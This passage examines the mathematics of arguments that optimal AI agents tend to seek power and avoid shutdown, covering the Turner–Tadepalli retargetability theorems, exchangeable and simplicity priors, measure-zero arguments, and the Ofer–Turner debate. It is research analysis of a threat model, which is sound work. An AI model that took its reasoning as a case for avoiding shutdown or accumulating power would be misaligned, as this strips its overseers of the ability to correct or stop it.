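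The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. In one small environment with uniform IID rewards, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast leads to a state with POWER 2/3. But going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 and going north with probability 1/3, because going north is a detour for most reward functions.

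Ofer, who also raised the problem of action logs, found a simpler case. There are five states in a row, and the last represents shutdown. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move to the next state, but it can never go back. The figures below are for uniform IID rewards and average reward.

| State | POWER | Probability that moving on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
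| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | – |

Moving on always lowers the agent's POWER, but in each of the first three states most reward functions favour moving on. Ofer's explanation was that a very patient agent never loses POWER by taking an action it can undo, because it can still reach everything it could reach before. Seeking POWER therefore means preferring reversible actions to irreversible ones. But if most of the places worth settling in lie beyond an irreversible step, most optimal policies take that step anyway.

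Turner replied that the example violates a condition. We can conclude that an action tends to be both optimal and POWER-seeking only if the two actions at a fork lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. Here, an agent that waits can still reach everything it could reach by moving on. Turner and colleagues also warn that their theorem for average reward covers where an agent ends up but not the actions it takes to get there. The theorem is correct about where the agent on the street ends up, since four in five reward functions have it stop before shutdown. The example therefore refutes the idea that optimal agents tend to seek POWER at every step, but not the claim about shutdown. Ofer was right that readers would struggle to tell which environments the theorems cover from their roughly twenty definitions.

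A dispute about a vase depended on the same distinction. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because it has more options while the vase is intact. Ofer objected that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, there is another that favours a broken one. If the robot can settle anywhere in the room with the vase intact or broken, and rewards are IID, half of all reward functions favour ending with a broken vase. But under average reward, none of them makes it strictly better to break the vase now, since the robot can always break it later.

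POWER and optimality probability can also differ because POWER is a mean, while optimality probability depends only on which option is better, not by how much. If the square of each reward is uniform in the earlier example, the absorbing state and the forced cycle both have an average reward of 2/3, so a patient agent has the same POWER in either. However, the absorbing state is better with probability 19/36.

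### The factor n

The 2021 theorems guarantee at least half of each orbit. Turner and colleagues asked whether having more permutations to choose from would guarantee more, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that it does. They also dropped the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. Instead of a reward function they consider θ, any setting that steers a decision procedure, and they compare the probabilities that the procedure picks an outcome from set A or from set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B with factor n if, within each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

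1. Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new settings all belong to the set of settings under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

Every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. To see why, suppose m settings favour A. By the first two conditions, each of the n permutations turns these into m settings that favour B and are under consideration. By the last condition, these n groups of m don't overlap, so at least nm settings favour B. A is therefore strictly favoured in at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit. The value of n is 2 for Pac-Man's three outcomes and 3 for the off/on environment under average reward.

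Without the condition about overlap, having two swaps that change the choice from death to fruit would not guarantee a ratio of two to one. Suppose the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are assigned in some order to death, cherry and apple, respectively, and a procedure chooses death for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and fruit for the other three arrangements. Whenever it chooses death, swapping death's number with either the cherry's or the apple's changes the choice to fruit. But the two swaps lead to the same three arrangements, so the ratio of fruit to death is three to three.

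Many procedures meet all the conditions. The table shows how several of them choose across the orbit of (10, 5, 0).

| Procedure | Members that favour fruit | Members that favour death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose each outcome with probability proportional to e^reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
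| Choose at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the last procedure is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli say the first four strictly favour fruit in two thirds of the orbit, but their figures give one third for the procedure that accepts anything worth at least 3. That procedure still satisfies the theorem, which requires at least twice as many permutations to strictly favour fruit as to strictly favour the alternative, because the counts are two and zero.

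An agent that tries to do as badly as possible avoids death as often as one that tries to do well. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any rule that chooses among outcomes based only on their expected utilities, provided the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one. The tendency arises because one set has more outcomes and the rule distinguishes outcomes only by their utilities.

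### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, permuting rewards among the actions gives a factor of 4 against going down, so the agent strictly prefers down for at most a fifth of the reward functions in each orbit.

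Suppose that going down the ladder is the only way to survive. If we permute the rewards of later outcomes instead, most reward functions favour going down, because a living agent can reach more outcomes. Both counts are correct, since the theorem applies to either list of rewards. They differ because one permutes rewards for actions and the other permutes rewards for consequences.

For a longer horizon, Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent has left the first room, since its items, points and location may differ. The factor is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

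Turner and Tadepalli then consider reinforcement learning, with a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item held at the end. They permute the values of the four kinds of item instead of the rewards of individual screens. Suppose a learning algorithm can explore three rooms beyond the first. The agent can end with nothing or a key if it stays in the first room, and can also end with a sword or both items if it leaves. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if the trained agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values will make it leave. This argument works only if the learner stops once it has the more valuable item. If the agent can get both items and both have positive value, an optimal agent leaves the room to get both, whichever is worth more.

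The result also depends on what the algorithm can learn. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of item values can make it leave. Go-Explore, a later method designed for thorough exploration, can probably be redirected to items all over the level. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general, though they call much of this speculation.

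### A bound for every exchangeable distribution

An exchangeable distribution is one that doesn't change when we swap the rewards of any two states. Suppose someone draws a reward function from such a distribution and tells us its orbit, but not which member it is. Since swapping states makes no difference, all members are equally likely. At most 1/(n + 1) of them strictly favour the smaller set, and this is true of every orbit, so

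P(the smaller set is strictly preferred) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

In the off/on environment under average reward, the bound is 1/4. It covers all IID distributions, whatever scale they are uniform on. It also covers distributions in which the rewards are not independent, such as an average over several scales when we are unsure which to use, or a distribution that gives one randomly chosen state a reward of 1 and every other state 0. The coin-toss rewards obey the bound too, because "off" is strictly best with probability 1/16, and the rest of the earlier 9/16 comes from ties.

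This improves on choosing a uniform distribution. Jaynes needed his symmetries to leave exactly one distribution of straws, whereas swapping states leaves infinitely many distributions over reward functions. These all obey the same bound, so nobody has to choose between them. The randomly generated utility functions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* have the same symmetry. If one set of gambles is a relabelled version of another, such a function is exactly as likely to rank some gamble in the first set above everything in the second as the other way round.

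The bound assumes exchangeability instead of a single distribution. Counting each member of an orbit once makes the same assumption within the orbit, so the counting argument again uses the principle of indifference, this time on a finite list of arrangements instead of a continuous quantity. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others in practice. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer who wants Pac-Man to eat fruit is less likely to pick (10, 5, 0) for death, cherry and apple than (0, 10, 5). An engineer who wants a robot to switch itself off when its work is done will give a high reward to being off.

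### When being alive matters in itself

Exchangeability requires O to be related to A in the same way that A is related to B. But A, B and C have something in common that O lacks, since the agent is still running in all three. Suppose the reward for each of them is the sum of a shared "alive" term and a term of its own, while O has only a term of its own. Let the individual terms be independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the shared term be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Under average reward, "off" is best if O's reward exceeds the other three, which has probability

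1/8 + (3/(4π)) · arcsin((1 + τ²)/(2 + τ²)).

| Standard deviation of the shared term | Probability that "off" is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.299 |
| 2 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.435 |
| 10 | 0.467 |

As τ grows, the shared term outweighs everything else. "Off" is then best whenever that term is negative, so the probability that "off" is best approaches 1/2. Adding more final states behind "on" lowers this probability much less than the counting argument suggests. With 1,000 of them instead of three, the probability is at most 1/1,001 under an exchangeable distribution, but about 0.37 with a shared term of standard deviation 10.

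The shared term doesn't have to average zero. If most goals give an agent some reason to be running, the mean is positive and "off" is less likely to be best. The mean is negative if running uses energy without furthering the goal, and "off" can then be best for most reward functions. We can't tell from the number of states which case applies.

### Which rearrangements make sense

The condition that permuted settings must stay within the set under consideration is also hard to meet. Real reward functions usually follow a rule, and most rearrangements break it. Suppose an image has two pixels and the reward is the number of black ones. The four possible images have rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2, which can be rearranged in 12 ways. Only 4 of these still make the reward a sum of separate contributions from each pixel. With three pixels, only 8 of the 1,120 rearrangements do. In the rest, the reward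 depends on particular combinations of pixels, with no simple pattern.

If we think a designer would only use rewards that add up over pixels, we can restrict the count to those 8, which Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows. But we then need permutations that never lead outside the 8. Swapping the roles of two pixels always stays within them, but swapping two arbitrary images usually doesn't. This is why it makes sense to permute the values of items in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The more structure we expect in a reward function, the fewer permutations are left, and the factor n may be much smaller than the ratio of outcomes.

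### Orbits that disagree

The method gives no answer if different orbits favour different options, because neither option is then favoured "for most" reward functions. This happens in the earlier example of an absorbing state and a forced cycle between two other states, under average reward. In the orbit of (1, 0, 0), the absorbing state is better only when its reward is 1, so the cycle is better for two of the three reward functions. In the orbit of (1, 1, 0), the cycle is better only when the absorbing state's reward is 0, so the absorbing state is better for two of the three.

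With three different rewards, the absorbing state is better in four of the six arrangements if the middle reward is closer to the highest than to the lowest, and in two of the six if it is closer to the lowest. Counting permutations fixes the weights of the arrangements within an orbit, but an overall probability also depends on how common each kind of orbit is, which depends on the scale of reward. If rewards follow the exponential scale r = −ln(1 − u), the middle reward is closer to the highest one third of the time, which gives the 4/9 found earlier.

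The same difficulty arises when the environment involves chance. Ofer described a version of Pac-Man in which one ghost moves at random. If Pac-Man survives the first step, no policy can guarantee a particular final screen, so every option that involves surviving is a mixture of outcomes. Immediate death leads to one screen with certainty. No permutation can turn a certain outcome into a mixture, so the symmetry conditions fail. Turner and colleagues accept that irregular randomness can make the conditions hard to satisfy, and leave almost symmetrical environments to future work.

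Even a little randomness can reverse the count in some orbits. In the off/on environment, suppose each action after "on" reaches its intended state with probability 99 percent and each of the other two with probability 0.5 percent. Take the orbit in which three of the four final states have reward 1 and one has 0. Without randomness, "on" is better for one member and ties with "off" for the other three. With randomness, "off" is better for those three, because O gives a reward of 1 while the best action after "on" gives an expected reward of 0.995.

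However, if rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1, the same randomness raises the probability that "off" is best from 0.25 to at most 0.26. The orbit that changed sides contains only reward functions with exact ties, which have probability zero under the uniform distribution.

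## Claims that hold for almost every reward function

Reward functions with exact ties have probability zero under every distribution with a density, whatever scale we use for rewards. If the exceptions to a claim together have probability zero under all these distributions, we can accept the claim without choosing among the distributions. Mathematicians say that such a claim holds for almost every reward function, or that it is generic.

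### Measure zero

A set in n-dimensional space has measure zero, or is null, if we can cover it with a finite or infinite list of cubes whose total volume is as small as we like. In two dimensions the cubes are squares, and N squares with sides of 1/N cover a line segment of length 1. Their total area is 1/N, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a large enough N, so the segment is null.

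A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse preserves null sets. Squaring positive rewards, for example, can change a probability of 1/2 to 1/4, but it can't change a probability of zero. Within a bounded region, such a change of coordinates stretches distances by at most some factor L, so a cube with side s ends up inside a cube with side L√n·s, and its volume grows by a factor of at most (L√n)^n. If the cubes covering a null set have total volume ε, the new cubes have total volume at most (L√n)^n·ε. Since the factor is fixed and ε can be as small as we like, the set is still null. We can cut an unbounded set into countably many bounded pieces and treat each one this way. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke note in *Prevalence* (1992) that a set which is null in one smooth coordinate system is null in all of them.

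Smoothness is necessary. Write a reward r between 0 and 1 in binary. For almost every r, half of the digits are ones. Let F(r) be the probability that a number is at most r when its binary digits are chosen by tossing a coin that gives a one with probability 2/3. F is continuous and strictly increasing, so u = F(r) identifies each reward uniquely. But if u is chosen uniformly, then two thirds of r's digits are ones, with probability 1. The numbers with this property form a null set on the r scale but have length 1 on the u scale. Requiring more regularity doesn't always help. *Differentiability of Lipschitz Functions in Lebesgue Null Sets* (2013) uses a measure on the line that puts all its weight on a null set, even though doubling the length of an interval multiplies its measure by at most a fixed factor.

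### Ties between options

In the off/on environment at γ = 0.9, "off" ties with "on, then action 1" when

0.9·H_off + 8.1·O = 0.9·H_on + 8.1·A,

where each letter stands for the reward of a state and H_off and H_on are the halfway states. This is one linear equation in seven unknowns, so its solutions form a flat six-dimensional set, which is null for the same reason as a line in a plane. In general, two visit distributions f and f′ tie when (f − f′) · r = 0, and Turner and colleagues prove that this has probability zero under every distribution with a density unless f and f′ are the same.

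A finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there are finitely many pairs to compare. The union of finitely many null sets is null, so almost every reward function ranks these policies' visit distributions without ties, and exactly one distribution is best. More than one policy may be best, because policies that produce the same visit distribution tie for every reward function. In the off/on environment, for example, 18 policies produce only four visit distributions.

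Reward functions that are indifferent between all options are even rarer, because every pair must tie. In the off/on environment, these ties impose three independent equations, so the set of indifferent reward functions has four dimensions instead of the full seven. Such reward functions are null in any environment with at least two different visit distributions.

These results apply to one discount rate at a time. If M is the highest of A's, B's and C's rewards, "off" and "on" tie when

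(1 − γ)(H_off − H_on) = γ(M − O).

At any given discount rate γ between 0 and 1, almost no reward function has a tie. But a reward function has a tie at some γ in that range whenever H_off − H_on and M − O have the same sign, which happens with probability 1/2 if rewards are IID and continuous.

The exceptions to a claim about "almost every" reward function can include ones that people commonly use. Programmers often give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. If A is the goal in the off/on environment, then B, C and O tie under average reward, so this reward function is one of the exceptions.

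### Why this can't compare "off" with "on"

Suppose O has reward 1 and A, B and C have reward 0. Under average reward, "off" is best by a margin of 1. If we change each of the four rewards by less than 1/2, O's reward stays above 1/2 and the others stay below 1/2, so "off" is still best. Inside the cube of rewards between 0 and 1, this region alone has volume 1/16.

The same argument works for any option that is uniquely optimal for some reward function. It has a positive margin there, so it remains uniquely optimal throughout a small ball of reward functions around the original, and this ball has positive volume. Turner and colleagues prove that such an option has positive probability under any prior that covers some cube of reward functions. The cube can be any size because multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of options, so we can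 move the original reward function into the cube.

"Off" and "on" are each uniquely optimal for some reward functions, so each has positive probability under every smooth prior with a positive density. The size of that probability depends on the prior, and changing only the coordinate for O's reward was enough to give "off" any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

We can use null sets to rule out some behaviour. If an agent can settle in either of two states, alternating between them is optimal under average reward only if their rewards are equal, so it is suboptimal for almost every reward function. More generally, an option that is never uniquely best can be optimal only when it ties with another, which happens for almost no reward function. We can therefore separate the options that are best for a region of reward functions from those that are best for almost none. Shutting down and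 staying on are both in the first group, and we can't work out a set's share of reward functions just from knowing that it is non-null.

### Fewer features, different exceptions

When reward depends on only a few features, the exceptions to a claim about almost every reward function can become the typical case. Suppose reward in the off/on environment depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead. A, B and C then tie under average reward for every choice of the two weights. These reward functions form a null set among all lists of seven rewards, but they are the only ones available to a designer who uses these two features.

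The proof about changes of coordinates doesn't apply here, because it only covers changes that we can reverse, and we cannot recover seven independent rewards from two weights.

The feature totals determine which ties remain rare. Let φ and φ′ be the total amounts of each feature that two options provide, discounted or averaged in the same way as reward. The options tie when (φ − φ′) · w = 0, where w is the list of weights. Almost no weights produce a tie if the totals differ, but all weights do if the totals are the same. For example, suppose a robot works in an orchard with two apple trees, and its features are the numbers of apples and pears picked. It must be indifferent between taking an apple from one tree or the other. If each tree had its own reward, almost every reward function would favour one of them.

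### Another meaning of "almost every"

Topology has a version of "almost every" that doesn't use volume. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that avoids the set. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is topologically generic if its exceptions form a meagre set. A generic property stays generic under every continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse, including the one based on the biased coin.

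But topological genericity can disagree completely with probability. The mathematician John Oxtoby's textbook *Measure and Category* (1971) splits the real line into a null set and a meagre set. The construction lists all the fractions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and for each whole number m it puts an interval of length 2^−(i+m) around each qᵢ. The intervals for a given m have a total length of at most 2^−m, yet every stretch of the line overlaps some of them, because every stretch contains fractions. The points that lie in at least one interval for each m form a null set. All other points form a meagre set, since the points outside the intervals for any one m are nowhere dense. If the reward for shutdown is a real number, then belonging to this null set is topologically generic, even though it has probability zero under every density.

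Hunt and colleagues collect examples from ordinary mathematics. One is a family of maps that rotate a circle by some angle and then distort it. Such a map has a stable repeating cycle for an open, dense set of angles, so every interval contains angles that produce a cycle. But when the distortion is small, an angle chosen uniformly at random is very unlikely to produce one. Showing that an open, dense set of reward functions has some property therefore does not show that most reward functions have it.

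The two notions agree about optimal behaviour in a finite MDP. The flat sets where options tie are both null and nowhere dense. The regions where "off" and "on" are uniquely best are open, so they are neither null nor meagre, and we can't use either notion to compare their sizes.

### Infinitely many states

Suppose a robot can settle anywhere in a corridor, and its reward R(s) is a continuous function of its position s between 0 and 1. The space of these reward functions has infinitely many dimensions, and Hunt and colleagues explain why such a space has no uniform volume, meaning one that stays the same when a set is moved. A ball of radius ε in this space contains infinitely many separate balls of radius ε/4, all of which would have the same volume. If the large ball had finite volume, each small ball would have volume zero. Countably many of these small balls can cover the whole space,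 so it would have volume zero too. Otherwise, every ball would have infinite volume.

Hunt and colleagues therefore define a substitute for null sets. A set is shy (other mathematicians say Haar null) if it lies inside a Borel set S for which some probability distribution on a compact region gives S and every shifted copy of S probability zero. A property is prevalent if its exceptions form a shy set. In finitely many dimensions, shy sets are exactly the null sets.

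The usual way to prove that a property is prevalent is to find a probe, a finite-dimensional family of changes. *Invariant Measures for Data-Driven Dynamical System Identification* (2025) explains that, whatever function we start from, almost every change in the family must give a function with the property. Reward functions restricted to values between 0 and 1 don't form a vector space, but *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a version of prevalence for convex subsets, which covers this case.

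With a probe we can check whether almost every reward function for the corridor has a single best place to settle. Add λs to the reward, where λ is any number, and let

M(λ) = max over s of (R(s) + λs).

M is a maximum of straight lines in λ, so it is convex. If two positions are both best at some λ, two lines with different slopes meet there and M has a corner. A convex function has at most countably many corners, so the best position is unique for almost every λ, and uniqueness is therefore prevalent.

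Almost every reward function for the corridor has a unique best position but many ties below it. Hunt and colleagues report that almost every continuous function on this interval has no derivative anywhere. The exceptions include every smooth reward, such as one that falls steadily with distance from a charging point. A function with no derivative anywhere can't rise or fall steadily throughout, since it would then have a derivative almost everywhere. It must turn back somewhere, and positions on either side of the turn have the same reward.

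In this space, a set can also be small in the topological sense but not in the sense of prevalence. *Haar null sets and the consistent reflection of non-meagreness* (2011) cites the result that the continuous functions with a finite or infinite derivative at some point form a meagre set that is not Haar null.

We can't use prevalence to compare shutting down with staying on either. If shutdown has its own reward, each option is uniquely best on an open set of reward functions, and *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025) proves that a nonempty open set is never Haar null. For sets that are neither shy nor prevalent, Hunt and colleagues suggest a finer measure, a lower and an upper density, based on how small and how large a set's probability can become when we shift it. For "off is best", these densities are 0 and 1, because whatever distribution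 we start with on a compact region, a large enough shift in the reward for shutdown makes "off" either certain to be best or certain not to be, depending on the direction.

### Why physicists can say "most"

Physicists similarly say that most arrangements of the molecules of a gas in a box, at a given total energy, have the same even temperature and pressure throughout. Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024), in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, call such a property typical if the exceptions have a very small measure. With about 10^20 particles, that measure can be of the order of 10^−200. In their view, a measure used only to define "most" gives no meaning to a statement such as "this set has probability 1/3". By that standard, the 1/4 for "off" would have no meaning either.

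The exceptions are also tiny in environments with vastly more outcomes after "on" than after "off", but their probability isn't zero, so priors can disagree about them. If one prior's density is at most K times another's, the exceptions are at most K times as probable under it, and K can be enormous when there are many states. If the two densities differ by up to 10 percent for each of 1,000 independent rewards, K can reach 1.1^1000, or about 10^41. Giving all living states a shared reward term raised the probability of "off" from at most 1/1,001 to about 0.37.

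Gases have many dimensions too, so physicists also need a reason for their choice of measure. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, gives two. One is that the measure should be invariant, meaning that a set of states keeps its size as the system evolves. Ordinary volume has this property for a gas, by a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Liouville. The other concerns how experimenters prepare a gas. They can't control the molecules precisely enough to put positive probability on a null set, and no open region is out of reach of every method of preparation. Werndl proves that all invariant measures that fit these preparations have the same null sets. If the system is also ergodic, which means that it does not divide into separate parts of positive measure that never mix, only one such measure remains. (A second version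 of the argument, for small exceptions, needs stronger assumptions about preparation.)

Invariance can favour a non-uniform distribution. Werndl's example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by 4x(1 − x). If x is uniform, it is below 1/4 with probability 0.25, but after one step the probability is 0.13. With the density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), the probability is 1/3 both before and after the step. This distribution is uniform in the coordinate y defined by x = sin²(πy/2). The dynamics therefore give a reason to treat one coordinate as the uniform one, which the cube factory example lacked.

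In an MDP, the environment moves the agent from state to state, but the reward function stays the same. Werndl observes that if every point in a system stays where it is, every measure is invariant, so invariance can't help us choose a measure. To use an argument from invariance, we would need a process that changes goals, such as training, and a measure that this process preserves.

The argument about preparation is also harder to apply. An experimenter can't place 10^20 molecules exactly, but a programmer can set a reward to exactly 1 or 0. The goals an agent learns might vary more smoothly, but we would still have to find out which ones training can produce and how often.

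## Priors chosen on principle, and simplicity

Even if no physical process singles out a measure on reward functions, a general rule for choosing priors might. One rule is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. Another is to give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions.

### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a distribution over a finite list is −Σ p log p, which is highest when every item has the same probability. In 1957 Jaynes proposed adopting the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit our information. If we know only that a die has six faces, this gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we also know that the average throw is 4.5 instead of 3.5, the rule shifts probability towards the high numbers and determines the exact probability of each face.

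For a continuous reward, the corresponding integral −∫ p log p dr changes when we change coordinates. A version that doesn't change is

H = −∫ p(r) log(p(r)/m(r)) dr,

where m is a base measure that says how much each stretch of the scale counts. If we know only the range of the reward, H is highest when p is proportional to m, so the rule returns the measure we put in. If m is even in every state's reward, we get the uniform distribution on the cube. If m is even in the square of O's reward instead, we get the distribution that raised the probability of "off" from 1/4 to 2/5. Jaynes acknowledged in 1968 that m is itself, up to a constant factor, the prior that describes complete ignorance, so we need some other way to find it.

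More information can narrow the gap. Suppose we learn that O's expected reward is 2/3, while the rewards of A, B and C are still uniform between 0 and 1. If m is uniform in O's reward x, the maximum-entropy density is proportional to e^(2.149x), and "off" is best with probability 0.418. If m is uniform in x², the density is still 2x because its mean is already 2/3. The probability is therefore still 0.400.

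People who agree on the base measure can still disagree about which facts to assume. If we know only the means and variances of some quantities, the maximum entropy distribution makes them independent and normal. Suppose the means are 0 and the variances are 1. If the quantities are the four final rewards, "off" is best with probability 1/4. If they are O's reward and the amounts by which A, B and C exceed it, the probability is 1/8. Converting one list into the other leaves all volumes unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from which variances we assume we know.

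Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, conclude that maximum entropy handles Bertrand's chords no better than the principle of indifference does, and that it creates a new paradox. Chechile, in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, argues that maximum entropy does resolve the problem. But that solution requires first deciding which quantity is the "primary variate" to which the principle applies, and for reward functions, that is the decision we wanted the principle to make for us.

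### Weighting goals by description length

During the dispute with Turner about action logs, Ofer suggested a different prior, which follows Occam's razor by giving more credence to reward functions with shorter descriptions.

To make this exact, choose a universal programming language, meaning one that can express any computation. The complexity K(R) of a reward function R is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A simplicity prior gives R the weight

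2^(−K(R)),

so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, and dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities.

Unlike a uniform distribution on the cube, this prior gives all its weight to a set of measure zero, because there are only countably many programs. Exact ties, which have probability zero under every density, are common under this prior. For example, the constant reward function, which makes every action optimal, is among the simplest. Simplicity also solves part of the Dreamland problem, because a short program will often give a thousand similar states the same reward.

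K depends on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(R) − K_V(R)| ≤ c for every R.

The proof uses an interpreter, a U program that runs V's programs. Putting it in front of V's shortest program for R gives a U program for R, so K_U(R) is at most K_V(R) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

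For very long descriptions, the fixed constant c is negligible. But in a simplicity prior the constant is in the exponent, so a reward function's weight in one language can be up to 2^c times its weight in the other. With c = 10, this factor is 1,024, which is enough to reverse a comparison.

| Shortest program for | Language U | Language V |
|---|---|---|
| A reward function that favours "on" | 30 bits | 40 bits |
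| A reward function that favours "off" | 35 bits | 35 bits |
| More likely goal | "on", by 32 to 1 | "off", by 32 to 1 |

If V also shortened the second program by 10 bits, to 25, the odds in favour of "off" would be 32,768 to 1. Ten bits is very short for an interpreter, and with c = 100, a single weight can change by a factor of about 10^30.

The constant matters less in prediction. If someone uses a simplicity prior to predict a long sequence of digits, a badly chosen language may cause extra mistakes at first, but enough data outweighs any fixed factor. A claim about most reward functions concerns an agent whose goal we have not observed, so we have no data to outweigh it.

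We can even design a language to fit a prior. Given any finite list of reward functions with probabilities p, we can assign each one a code word of about −log₂ p bits and require a very long prefix before any other program. The language is still universal, and on this list its simplicity prior matches p to within a factor of about two. Much as every smooth prior is uniform in some coordinates, every prior over a finite list is close to a simplicity prior in some language. The claim that simple goals are more likely is therefore informative only if we define simplicity without looking at which goals are likely.

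### Simple goals with complicated permutations

An exchangeable distribution gives equal weight to every arrangement of the same rewards among the states, but a simplicity prior doesn't. Suppose the first 500 of 1,000 numbered states have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. A short program can express this rule. There are about 2^994.7 ways to choose which 500 states have reward 1, but fewer than 2^985 programs are shorter than 985 bits, and each computes at most one reward function. So fewer than one arrangement in 800 has a program that short. If the program for the arrangement above takes 50 bits, that arrangement has at least 2^935 times the weight of almost any other.

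The bound of 1/(n + 1) for exchangeable distributions therefore no longer applies, and adding states after "on" may make little difference. Suppose there are 1,023 final states after "on" and one after "off", and consider only goals that reward a single final state. Two sensible ways to describe a machine with an off switch then give different results. If the language numbers all 1,024 states, naming any of them takes 10 bits, so "off" is best with probability 1/1,024. Another language might use one bit to say whether the agent is off or on, and 10 more bits to identify the state if it is on. Naming the shutdown state then takes 1 bit and naming any other takes 11, so "off" is best with probability about 1/2.

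### What Ofer and Turner concluded

Ofer thought that statements about most reward functions would deserve attention if someone drew an AI's reward function uniformly at random, which nobody does. Ofer proposed weighting each reward function by the chance that we will encounter an AI that pursues it, and thought this required a simplicity prior. On this view, adding an action log should not remove instrumental convergence, because few of the reward functions that depend on the log are simple. For example, with two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible logs, and a reward function that assigns an arbitrary zero or one to each log takes about a million bits to describe.

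Turner doubted that a simplicity prior would have this effect, because many simple reward functions depend on the log, such as one that rewards any log beginning with "off". Turner still expected instrumental convergence in practice, because the goals people might give an agent have a lot of structure, and suggested that a simplicity prior might be a first approximation to that structure.

Both were right about the reward functions they had in mind. If a goal rewards one particular sequence of k two-way choices, its description needs about k bits to specify the sequence. There are 2^k such sequences, so these goals together get about as much prior probability as one goal whose description doesn't have to specify a sequence. Half of the sequences begin with "off". Suppose such goals make up a share w of the prior, and "off" is best with probability 1/4 under the rest. The overall probability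 that "off" is best is then 1/4 + w/4. The choice of description language determines w, and the invariance theorem does little to restrict w.

Turner also proved a theorem about simplicity priors. In the off/on environment, let φ be a permutation of the states that turns every reward function favouring "off" into one favouring "on". A program can compute the original reward function and then apply φ, so the permuted version needs at most C extra bits, where C is the length of the code for φ plus a small overhead. Different originals give different permuted versions, so adding up the weights gives

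P("on" is strictly best) ≥ 2^(−C) · P("off" is strictly best).

Turner concluded that goals that avoid power can't be much simpler than goals that seek it. He acknowledged that the bound is weak. Even if C is only 15 bits, the bound guarantees only that "on" gets at least 1/32,768 of the weight of "off". Turner thought the true ratio was probably much larger, since many permutations would work and there are other ways to write programs for power-seeking goals.

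In the first version of the result, C did not depend on the environment. Turner later withdrew this claim, because a program that searches for a suitable permutation needs a description of the environment to check each candidate. The guarantee is therefore weaker in more complex environments.

Having many suitable permutations doesn't necessarily help either. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that for each reward function without a given tendency, there would be N others that have it and are only slightly more complex. A commenter pointed out that specifying one of the N takes about log₂ N bits. Each therefore gets about 1/N of the original function's weight, and all N together weigh about as much as the original. Shah withdrew the argument but still expected similar results in practice.

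The theorem also works in reverse. Swapping O and A turns every reward function for which A is uniquely best under average reward into one for which O is. If swapping any two final states costs at most C bits, and we leave out ties, the probability that "off" is best must lie between

1/(1 + 3·2^C) and 2^C/(2^C + 3).

For C = 2, the limits are about 0.08 and 0.57. For C = 15, they are about 0.00001 and 0.9999. The theorem guarantees both options some weight, but it doesn't establish which has more.

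### Counting the ways of counting

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *counting arguments in ai safety*, applies Bertrand's paradox to the goals of AI systems. It responds to the argument that a superintelligent AI will probably have a goal incompatible with human survival, because compatible goals occupy a tiny part of the space of possible goals. The post replies that "random" has no meaning until we know how the sampling works. Describing complicated minds by their goals alone may distort proportions, much as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope also trace the argument's flaw to the principle of indifference, but the 2026 post holds that counting arguments provide some evidence.

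A commenter objected that the paradox only moves the problem up a level. The commenter argued that there are many possible spaces of goals, and that friendly goals rarely make up a large share of a space unless someone builds it to favour them. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and open to the same objections.

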